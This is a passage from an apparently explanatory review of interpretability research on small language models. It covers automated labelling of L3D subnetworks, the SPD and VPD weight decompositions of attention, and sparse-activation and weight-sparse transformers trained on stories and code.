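Second, the prompt explained that a component can have different roles when its activation is positive and when it is negative. The researchers had noticed that some components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign. L3D could have the same problem, because it takes the absolute value of each coefficient before it ranks the texts. Perhaps subnetwork 18 has one sign for "shook his" and the other for "look at each". If so, printing the signs would make it possible to replace its poor label with an accurate one for each sign.

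Two query components in the second attention layer tend to be active on the tokens right after the first token of a text, but the researchers say the automated labeller also seems to have missed this pattern. The labeller received examples of words, which would make a pattern based on position hard to notice. L3D's random excerpts would make it hard for people to notice too.

### Scoring a label

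A plausible label may still be wrong, so researchers test labels on texts that the labeller did not use. In one common test, a second language model uses only the label to predict how active the labelled part will be at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses this test to choose between explanations.

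A label can get a high correlation even if it misses weak activity. Suppose a part's true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the label missed one of the two tokens on which the part was active.

A simpler test asks only whether the part is active or not. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text. A language model writes a description from at most five top samples, the same number that L3D prints, and then has to separate new active samples from random inactive ones. The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the samples picked out by the label are really active) and recall (how many of the active samples the label picks out):

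$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In early results, the score typically rose by about 0.2 when the labeller also received heatmaps of the attention heads. This suggests that attention patterns are worth including in the evidence.

Nobody has published such scores for L3D, but the phrase counts for TinyStories put a rough upper limit on the scores for the label "excerpts with 'Once upon a'". Subnetwork 5 is active on more than twice as many excerpts as should contain the phrase, so the label's recall is at most 0.42 and its F1 score at most 0.59, even with perfect precision. Subnetwork 80 is active on far fewer excerpts than should contain it, so the label's precision is at most 0.27 and its F1 score at most 0.42. All five top texts for each subnetwork fit the label.

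*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and *Weights Read and Write Features* use a different test, intruder detection, which doesn't involve a label. In the version in *Weights Read and Write Features*, a language model receives four texts on which a component is active and one from another component that is active about equally often, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The researchers ran ten trials for each of 200 components per method.

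*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that scores improved drastically when the test ignored texts on which a component had only slight importance (below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). The components then did about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the standard way. Transcoders are networks that learn to imitate MLP layers using sparse features. Leaving out the weak cases makes the labels look better, but the researchers had good reason to do it here, because removing components wherever their importance was below 0.1 raised the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Researchers would need to run a similar check on L3D before dismissing the weaker activity of subnetwork 65 as unimportant.

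Intruder detection can also give a high score to a redundant decomposition. *Weights Read and Write Features* points out that the score could be high even if every component meant the same thing, so it adds a measure of how much the components' active tokens overlap. Subnetworks 0 and 81 in L3D are a small example. Their top texts all end in "From that", so either set would be easy to tell apart from unrelated texts, but nobody could spot an intruder from subnetwork 81 among the texts for subnetwork 0.

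### Scores that don't depend on the label

A scoring model might also do well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests for such shortcuts in data on GPT-2 features. The researchers trained a 22.7-million-parameter text encoder to read an explanation and a snippet and predict which tokens activate the feature. They then trained the same encoder again with the explanation left blank. If the second version does nearly as well on new features, a good score is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

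This problem would be severe with L3D's published texts, because each one ends at the token the subnetwork affects most, so a scorer could learn to always choose the last token. A fair test would use complete excerpts, including some on which the subnetwork is inactive.

A control with random weights matters for labels too. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) cites a conference paper by Heap and colleagues titled "Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers". The same problem could affect L3D. In a story model with random weights, all texts ending in "Thank" would still have the same embedding at the last position, and their gradients might be similar enough for L3D to group them. The top texts would then look as coherent as those of subnetwork 59. The logits would differ, because an untrained model has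 not learned to connect "Thank" with "you". A label based only on the top texts is therefore weaker evidence of something learned than one that also explains the logits.

### Whether a list of labels is an explanation

Chrisman and colleagues question whether a circuit is any more informative than the features it computes if people can't interpret a subnetwork's structure beyond describing its end results. Every label in the tally describes end results. The two lists give little basis for any other kind of label, because they show only where a text stops and which next tokens change. Choosing a middle block doesn't avoid this, since a list of logits describes any computation in terms of the next token.

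*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar distinction. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activation in English, and training rewards it when the activation can be rebuilt from the description. As the title suggests, a description that makes this possible may still only identify what is in the activation without explaining it.

A related disagreement on LessWrong concerns how complete an explanation should be. Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote both the L3D paper and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that many people in interpretability want to describe every part of a network to make sure that all of it looks safe. He compares such a description to a list of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla, given to someone who lacks a basic understanding of combustion engines. For now, he would rather learn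 enough to sketch by hand a program that can talk.

In the discussion, one commenter expected a full explanation of a one-layer TinyStories model to be a bunch of heuristics, mostly word pairs, word triples and slightly more complicated variants, and wasn't sure it would reveal anything about GPT-4. Another thought that really understanding such a model would still be a big advance, since GPT-4 and human minds may also be bunches of heuristics. A participant who spent a morning with the models came to think it would be a decent research project, and suggested asking whether the resulting code and lookup tables feel compressed or whether there seems to be a simpler explanation. Someone else preferred a model with three or four layers, because it would have at least one middle layer and might contain some small circuits.

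*The Heuristics Hypothesis* argues that heuristics are enough, and that interpretability should study them rather than features. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a lookup table. On this view, networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Maybe a Bag of Heuristics Is All There Is*, objects that the idea predicts nothing and can't be proved wrong, so it only seems to explain something.

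That objection applies to labels that people write after reading the top texts and never test. Nguyen's after-the-fact rules for TinyStories have the same weakness. But a specific heuristic can be shown to be wrong. For example, the activation fraction is enough to show that "active on excerpts with 'Once upon a'" is an incomplete description of subnetwork 5. So the hypothesis becomes useful once someone writes down the heuristics and checks them on new texts.

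Even 100 labels that passed such a check wouldn't be the program Bushnaq wants. L3D's subnetworks don't sum to the attention block, so the list of labels doesn't include a rule for combining subnetworks when several are active on the same text.

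## Splitting attention weights into rank-one components

Some methods break down a model's weights, whereas L3D breaks down gradients. The pieces add up to the original weight matrices, so researchers can remove any subset and run the model on the rest. They use these ablations both to find the pieces and to test them.

### From whole-model pieces to rank-one components

The first of these methods was attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues published in early 2025. It splits a network into pieces, each as large as the network's full list of weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every piece contributes, keeps the top few, and trains those to reproduce the original output. The training also makes the pieces add up to the original weights and pushes them toward low rank.

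Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe its problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Splitting a model into a hundred pieces takes a hundred times the model's memory. Researchers also have to choose in advance how many pieces an input needs, and the method recovered the known circuits of toy models only within a narrow range of settings. Like L3D, it also relies on gradients, which can be a poor measure of what matters.

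Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^T$$

Component $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A matrix can have more components than dimensions, which leaves room for computations in superposition.

SPD also learns a causal importance $g_c(x)$ for every component on every input. Removing all or part of a component with importance 0 doesn't change the model's output, while a component with importance 1 has to stay. Each component has a small network that predicts its importance from the dot product of $v_c$ with the input.

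Nobody can try every possible combination of removals, so SPD tries random ones. It gives each component a strength $m_c$ and runs the model with the altered matrix:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T$$

Here $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with an importance of 0.6 gets a strength between 0.6 and 1, and one with an importance of 0 gets a strength between 0 and 1.

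For a model with $N$ weights in its matrices, training minimizes the sum of four losses:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l} \Big\lVert W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^T \Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1 D_{\text{all}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{single}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The first term makes the components add up to the original matrices, indexed by $l$. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the divergence between the original output and the output with random strengths in every matrix. $D_{\text{single}}$ is the average divergence when SPD alters only one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalizes importance. Without it, SPD could give every component an importance of 1 and reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything. Splitting an important component into two halves doesn't reduce the penalty, because the model would still need both halves.

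Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD found the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Braun and colleagues used, and in two harder ones where the earlier method worked poorly. But each component belongs to a single matrix, so a circuit that involves several matrices appears as several components. Researchers then have to group these, which is easy only if they already know the right answer.

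### An example with two components

Suppose a matrix copies a vector of two numbers, and the vector is always (1, 0) or (0, 1). One decomposition has component A copy the first number and component B copy the second. For the input (1, 0), B contributes nothing at any strength, so its importance is 0, while A's is 1.

Another decomposition adds up to the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

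For the input (1, 0), the first of these components gives (0.5, 0.5) and the second gives (0.5, −0.5), so both are necessary. If SPD gave the second an importance of 0 and its random strength happened to be 0.4, the output would be (0.7, 0.3). Each input therefore requires a total importance of 2, compared with 1 for A and B, so the penalty favors A and B. If the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the penalty would favor the other pair, so the result depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

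It also depends on the size of the penalty, $\beta_3$. With squared error as the divergence, ignoring the second component in the other pair adds about 0.17 to the loss on average. If $\beta_3$ is 0.05, the loss is 0.10 with both components and 0.22 with one, so SPD would keep both. If $\beta_3$ is 0.3, the losses are 0.60 and 0.47, so ignoring a component that the model needs would give a lower loss.

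### Changes for transformers

In SPD's original form, the importance of a component depends only on the vector at one position. This causes a problem in transformers, because two tokens with the same vector can matter to different degrees if an attention head attends to only one of them. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith proposed a solution in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They used a one-layer, single-head attention network to combine information from all positions before SPD predicts the importances.

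A test of splitting attention weights into rank-one components used a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs, trained on an induction task. A special token appears somewhere in a sequence of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The expected solution is the two-head induction circuit.

SPD could use up to 100 components per matrix but needed only one for each query and key matrix and one for the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith think this is because that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which requires more than one direction. When they removed the position information from the first head's query, its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as expected for a head that looks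 one token back.

So SPD can recover a known attention circuit, but Christensen and Smith scored only the prediction at the end of each sequence. The decomposed model's attention pattern nearly matched the original's in the second layer (a divergence of 0.002) but not in the first (0.385), probably because most of the first layer's attention doesn't affect the final prediction.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. With so little text, training can produce a false decomposition that builds a shortcut to the right answer out of components the original model doesn't use for these sentences, and gives almost everything else an importance of 0. To make such a shortcut harder to build, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time and kept the original weights in the others.

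The decomposition had 96 active components. Suppressing two of them in the first MLP, one active on "obe" and one on "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on 100 other facts. For Woods, suppressing a single component was enough, and the edited model could still name him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This is decent evidence that the components affect specific facts, but not that the first MLP stores them. Christensen and Smith also show that GPT-2 can still produce "basketball" after they remove the entire MLP where editing that fact works best.

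### Adversarial ablations

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a stricter method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They used it to decompose a four-layer language model with a width of 768 and six heads per layer, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large text dataset that includes scientific papers, web pages and computer code. Because the model wasn't trained specifically on simple stories, its circuits can only suggest what to look for in a model that was.

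The main change from SPD is that the method sets the unimportant components not only to random strengths but also to the most damaging strengths an optimizer can find. Random strengths alone are a weak test because the components' effects tend to cancel out. Suppose that 200 components have an importance of 0 on some text. At full strength, half of them raise the logit of "park" by 0.1 each and the other half lower it by 0.1 each. Random strengths typically change the logit by only about 0.4, but an optimizer can raise it by 10 by keeping the components that raise it at full strength and removing the rest.

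Random strengths also rarely come close to removing all the unimportant components at once. With 1,000 such components, the average strength is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53. This may be why VPD's advantage over an otherwise identical run without the adversary was greatest when the researchers turned the unimportant components down almost completely.

The researchers insist on testing every combination of components because a decomposition can pass a simpler test without explaining anything. For example, one could create a separate component for each training text, designed only to produce the right output for that text, and add one more to make the sum match the original weights. Removing all the components for other texts at once would give perfect results, but leaving some of them on would interfere and make the output wrong. A decomposition that works under every combination also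 lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains one text and another set explains a second text, the model should handle both texts with the two sets together.

But an unlimited adversary would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive circuits each cause a little interference, and an adversary could make it all add up in one direction, as in the example with "park". For the main evaluation, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same settings for every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many texts and can't exploit the noise in a single one.

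VPD also adds a penalty for components that are important too often. For a component whose importance is always 0 or 1, and which is important at $n$ positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

One component that is important at 500 positions would score about 4,484, while two that are important at 250 positions each would score about 3,986 in total. The lower total pushes VPD to separate two unrelated computations that could fit into one rank-one matrix.

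A single transformer uses the model's activations to predict how much each component matters on a given text. Going by the dimensions listed in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The rule for deciding which components matter is therefore complex, even though the components themselves are simple.

### How sparse and faithful the components are

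VPD used about 10,000 of a possible 38,912 components for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, are important at each position. The second attention block, which the researchers studied most closely, uses 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output components.

To see how much of the model's ability the components capture, the researchers measured its loss on new text with different sets of components:

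| Components | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. Even an increase from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model back to about an eighth of the way through training. According to the paper, few other decompositions report this measure. One exception is a dictionary with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4, which scored 10 percent.

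The results against the adversary are much worse. With 20 steps of search, it raised the divergence from the original model to 0.83. The divergence was 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of only about 8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components ruins the model completely. The researchers don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs, but they think much more is achievable.

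They also checked whether the number of components used depends on how many they allow. Decompositions with half, two and four times the original capacity all used between 6,500 and 7,000 components (by a slightly different count from the one above), while the dictionaries they compared against used almost all their available entries. This is an advantage over L3D, where it's hard to tell whether several subnetworks predict "not" after "did" because of the model or because of the choice of 100 subnetworks.

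VPD does less well on repeatability. The researchers ran it with five random seeds and compared each component with its closest match in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that components read and 0.48 for those they write, but only 0.28 for the two combined. Untrained components scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Some dictionaries did much better, with scores up to 0.81. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a component from a single run is weak evidence for a distinct part of the model.

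### Attention scores as sums over pairs

Decomposing the query and key matrices also decomposes the attention scores. In head $h$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,k} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_{i-j}\, u^h_k\big)\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over the query components and $k$ over the key components. (The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every pair.) The vector $u^h_c$ is the part of the component's output that goes to head $h$. The matrix $R_{i-j}$ rotates it by an amount that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model represents word order.

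The middle factor depends only on the weights, so the researchers can calculate how strongly two components interact at any distance without running the model. The whole term is the pair's contribution to the score on a particular text. If the query and key components have readings of 2 and 3, and the middle factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

This would be harder to do in TinyStories-8M, whose learned position vectors mix the effect of distance with everything else in the residual stream.

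The formula also shows how one component can act through several heads. Each component has a single reading direction for the whole block, but its output has a separate part for each head. In the second attention block, no query or key component has all its weight in one head, and the value and output components are similarly spread out. This is only weak evidence that components act through several heads, because a component could have weight in a head without affecting what the head does. The researchers therefore looked at three kinds of attention behavior in more detail.

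#### The previous token

Head 1 of this block puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads also attend there. The researchers looked for a pair of components that could explain this and found query component 316 and key component 329. These have the largest weights in their matrices and are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, respectively. Judging by the weights, they interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones in several heads.

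Removing query component 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends there. Removing any other query component made no noticeable difference. Subtracting only the query-key pair's contribution from the attention scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. This second test matters because component 316 also interacts with other keys, so removing it affects more than one behavior. Together, the results are good evidence that a single mechanism controls attention to recent tokens in most of the block's heads.

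The model may need several heads to move information about the same token because each head can carry only 128 numbers. What the heads read from the residual stream overlaps about as much as random matrices do, or slightly less, which suggests that they move different information. The researchers describe this evidence as weak.

In the princess example, a value component in the last attention block reads from "princess" that the character is female, and an output component uses this at "lost" to make "her" more likely. The query and key components involved are active almost everywhere, so the model seems to use its ordinary attention to the previous token rather than a special search for characters. Removing the output component changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

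#### The last punctuation mark

Query component 316 also interacts with key component 119, which is important on about 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation marks, brackets and line breaks, and some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair interacts most strongly at longer distances. It makes head 4 attend to punctuation many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to punctuation only a few tokens back.

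The evidence comes from the weights and from inspecting attention patterns on selected texts. The researchers report no ablation of this pair. They suggest the model uses the information to close brackets, continue lists and keep track of quotations.

Their analysis of how the model predicts a closing bracket offers some indirect support. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Both key components, 329 and 119, are among those needed at the opening bracket. Removing the output components of this attention block that were involved in the prediction lowered the probability to 0.015. Doing the same in the next attention block lowered it to 0.02 and made ")" more likely, so the model could apparently still predict a closing bracket but not which kind. But these tests remove the results of several attention mechanisms at once, so they can't show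 how much key component 119 contributes.

L3D's subnetworks 31 and 47, which affect opening quotation marks, might belong to a similar mechanism in the story model. If so, the block should attend from "said," to the punctuation that ended the previous quotation.

#### "There is" and "it is"

The third behavior involves query component 308, which activates strongly on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But the component usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem" or "it is unusual". After "he" or "they", it activates just as strongly, but removing it usually doesn't affect the output.

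The pair formula explains this, because a query component affects attention only when it is paired with a matching key. Component 308 interacts strongly with two keys, 218 and 485. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". "He was" has a matching query but no matching key, so the pair adds almost nothing to the attention score.

Both interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere, so this behavior is much less spread out across heads than attention to the previous token. It is also imprecise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers don't report ablating these pairs either. The explanation fits the weights and the selected texts, but what later layers do with the information remains open.

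TinyStories would be a good dataset for testing this mechanism because many of its stories begin with "there was". One could check whether a query component for "was" is important after "there" but not after "Tom", and whether removing that component makes the model worse at introducing new characters.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a component does one job, changing it should affect only that job. The researchers tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face (":" followed by "o") without affecting colons in ordinary text.

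They found six components in the third layer's MLP that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and picked one. They left its reading direction $v$ alone and replaced its writing direction $u$ with one that raises the logit of "o":

$$W' = W - \Big(u + \alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\lVert e_o \rVert}\Big) v^T$$

Here $e_o$ is the direction that the model's final matrix maps to "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because this component's readings on emoticons are negative.

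The edit made "o" more likely. To measure its side effects, the researchers computed the divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all text where the component isn't important. For comparison, they trained small low-rank changes to the same weight matrix, using examples of the desired behavior and a penalty for changing anything else.

With only 10 examples, the trained change had smaller side effects near emoticons than the hand edit, but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. The researchers say they cherry-picked this task because the model has a few components that deal only with emoticons. They see more promise for hand edits where labelled examples are scarce or where people need to understand the change.

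Another weakness in the comparison is that the component itself determined which positions counted as emoticons, both for measuring success and for choosing the training examples. The test therefore can't show how often the edit misses emoticons for which the component isn't important. The edit also changes an MLP component, so it doesn't show that editing an attention component would be as predictable.

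### Computations that are active on most tokens

In an online discussion of VPD, one commenter asked whether it works only for computations that matter on a small share of tokens. The commenter expected the most important circuits, such as those behind deception, to be active on many tokens, and doubted that transformers are very sparse in general.

One of the researchers replied that VPD can find components that are active almost everywhere, such as the pair for attention to the previous token. He agreed that it would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all were active at every position. But he expected this to become much more manageable once they weren't all active all the time, because separating them would then lower the training loss. He didn't know whether VPD could already do this in practice.

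The reply answers only part of the objection, because finding one pair that is always active is easier than separating two computations that nearly always occur together. L3D has the same difficulty. In a toy model, it merged inputs that were always active together. In children's stories, keeping track of the main character could well matter at almost every position, and neither method has been tested on such a computation.

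The commenter did think small transformers might have satisfying sparse explanations, and the researchers' own experience with stories points in that direction. They also decomposed a two-layer model of the same design, which they had trained on SimpleStories, and found its components and circuits cleaner than the larger model's. But they describe this result in only a few sentences and note that the stories cover a much narrower range of text. It's therefore hard to know whether the components are cleaner because of the smaller model or the simpler stories.

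VPD could also be compared directly with L3D. The researchers point out that any gradient can be expressed in terms of VPD's components, so if someone decomposed TinyStories-8M with VPD, they could express L3D's subnetworks in those terms too. Subnetwork 59, for example, might turn out to consist mostly of a few components that are important after "Thank". If hardly any of it lay in the directions that the important components cover, that would suggest L3D had picked up how sensitive the prediction of "you" is, not a mechanism that produces the prediction.

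## Training story models so that their circuits are sparse

When two decompositions of a trained model disagree, it's hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows the true parts of a model trained on real text. Researchers can instead constrain the model during training so that its own parts are easy to read. Korznikov and colleagues trained the Sparse Transformer this way on TinyStories. This is the model whose hunger neuron helps it predict "eat".

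### Eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer has five layers, a width of 256 and eight attention heads per layer. Its attention blocks are ordinary, and only its MLPs are sparse. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width, and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Each row of $V_{\text{in}}$ is the pattern that one neuron responds to, and the matching column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. ReLU sets negative activations to zero. TopK then keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero, so the output at any position is a weighted sum of at most eight vectors. Because only eight of the thousands of neurons can be active at a position, training tends to make each neuron specialize.

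Korznikov and colleagues call the model a testbed with a ground truth. They know exactly which vectors the MLP added for any text, so they can check whether another method finds the same ones. They also claim that people can understand individual neurons. The model's design doesn't guarantee this, so they tested 100 random neurons per model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then tried to use the description to separate ten new texts on which the neuron was active from ten on which it wasn't.

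| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.500 |

Extra width explains only a little of the difference, since the dense model with the same number of neurons scored much lower. However, the test favored texts with strong activations, so a neuron could score well even if its weaker activity made no sense.

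The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand. They say the model's neurons specialize in surface-level syntax, the states of characters, and simple narrative conventions. One neuron activates on "who" after a story introduces a character. Another activates on "from" in phrases like "tired from playing". A third activates on "lesson" in "learned a lesson", and the tokens it promotes most are "day" and "that".

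The published examples include moderate and weak activations as well as the strongest, and some labels fit the weak ones poorly. One neuron is most active on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It is also active, at about a tenth of its peak, on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", where no surprise follows.

### What sparsity costs

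To measure the cost, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, with seven MLP widths and either 8, 16, 32, 64 or an unlimited number of active neurons. If $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the model's width and $K$ is the number allowed to be active, the loss on new stories is roughly

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, halving the number of active neurons raises the loss by about 1 percent, while doubling the width lowers it by about 2.6 percent. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase.

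The main model reaches a loss of 1.466 with about 21 million MLP weights. A dense model reaches the same loss with an eighth of the neurons, or about 2.6 million MLP weights. The extra weights are manageable in a small story model, but widening the MLPs has limits. With 64 times the model's width and eight active neurons, 22.9 percent of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5 percent in the main model. All 35 models used the same random seed, so we don't know how much these numbers would vary by chance.

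### From "hungry" to "eat"

For the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the 11-neuron circuit that predicts "eat" runs from the first layer to the last. Neurons that respond to single words are in the first layer, and those that respond to hunger and a named character are in the first two. Neurons in the last three layers carry forward the signal that a verb comes next and directly promote "eat". According to Korznikov and colleagues, the rule is roughly to predict a verb about eating food if a named, hungry character is looking for something to do.

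The researchers removed only neurons, so the circuit leaves out the attention heads that carry the information about hunger to the final "to", seven tokens later. It therefore gives a better account of which facts the model combines than of how those facts reach the same position.

To find the circuit, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of "eat". They then added neurons step by step, keeping several candidate circuits at each step instead of only the best one. They tested each circuit for sufficiency and necessity by setting neurons to zero, and did the same for 15 more texts. These are six of the 16 results:

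| Text ends in | Next word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of its probability | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| went looking for something to | eat | 11 | 19.8% |
| turned into a handsome | prince | 14 | 13.9% |
| watered it every | day | 12 | 14.9% |
| saw a mouse and started to | chase | 13 | 46.7% |
| looked in the | mirror | 3 | 90.5% |
| ran out the | door | 49 | 1.6% |

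The last column is relative to the full model's probability. The median circuit needs 12 neurons, and only one of the 16 texts needs more than 50. For "mirror", three neurons are enough to make the prediction, but the model can predict the word almost as well without them. Other neurons must therefore support the same word, and the three-neuron circuit leaves out most of what the model does there.

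As a control, the researchers removed 11 random neurons, which left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This control is very weak if they drew the neurons from the whole model. On a ten-token text, at most 80 neurons per layer can be active, or 400 in total out of the model's 40,960, so 11 random neurons would all be inactive about nine times out of ten. A fairer control would remove random neurons that are active on the text.

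Each circuit also comes from a single text and is scored on that same text. Testing the "eat" circuit on "Lily was starving, so she looked for something to" would be a simple way to check whether it relates to hunger in general.

### Sparse autoencoders on the testbed

Because the true vectors are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. They trained one on the output of the third layer's MLP, with 8,192 dictionary entries and eight active at a time. These settings match the MLP exactly, so the autoencoder could have learned a perfect dictionary. They also trained a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input.

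For each neuron, they found the learned vector closest in direction to the one the neuron really adds, then averaged the cosines of these angles:

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (squared, normalized) | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine with the closest match | 0.465 | 0.709 |

Cosines of 0.465 and 0.709 correspond to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions would give a cosine of about 0.24. So the autoencoder rebuilt the MLP's output well using mostly the wrong vectors. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity settings and two other types of dictionary, each with three random seeds.

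The researchers suggest that an autoencoder can learn directions that help it reconstruct activations but that the model doesn't use. A transcoder has less freedom because it must also learn when to use each direction. The average may slightly understate how well both methods do, since it counts rare neurons as much as common ones. One of the 20 neurons they examined by hand is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens, so a dictionary has few examples to learn from.

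L3D could have the same problem, since it also learns its directions by reconstruction, though it reconstructs gradients rather than activations. Researchers could use the testbed to evaluate the rank-one methods fairly directly on MLPs, because each neuron corresponds to a rank-one piece of each MLP matrix, but the testbed has no comparable ground truth for attention.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

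In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried a more drastic constraint, which also covers attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models with most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations mildly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

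The sparse models were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not on stories. Ten billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, a choice inspired by TinyStories, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. The models also had a table that scored every possible next token from the current token alone. This table could handle pairs like "Thank you", which left the sparse weights free for predictions that need more context.

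#### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. They searched by training a mask over the model's parts, with a penalty on the number kept. Each part was a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single number that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They deleted a part by fixing it at its average activation.

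When the sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections. Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient for a task. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers deleted only the circuit from the full model, and the model's performance on the task collapsed.

The simplest circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. It closes a string that opened with `("` or `('`, in two steps:

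1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it always looks for an opening mark, copies the sign, and raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

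This is a complete account of an attention computation, including why the head attends where it does, which L3D's lists leave out.

The explanation of a circuit for closing nested lists is detailed enough to predict the model's mistakes. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a second closes two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. If this is right, a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close too many brackets, and a very long list should dilute the average until the model closes too few. Gao and colleagues confirmed both mistakes, and the full model makes the second one too. These confirmed predictions are much stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on the task used to find the circuit.

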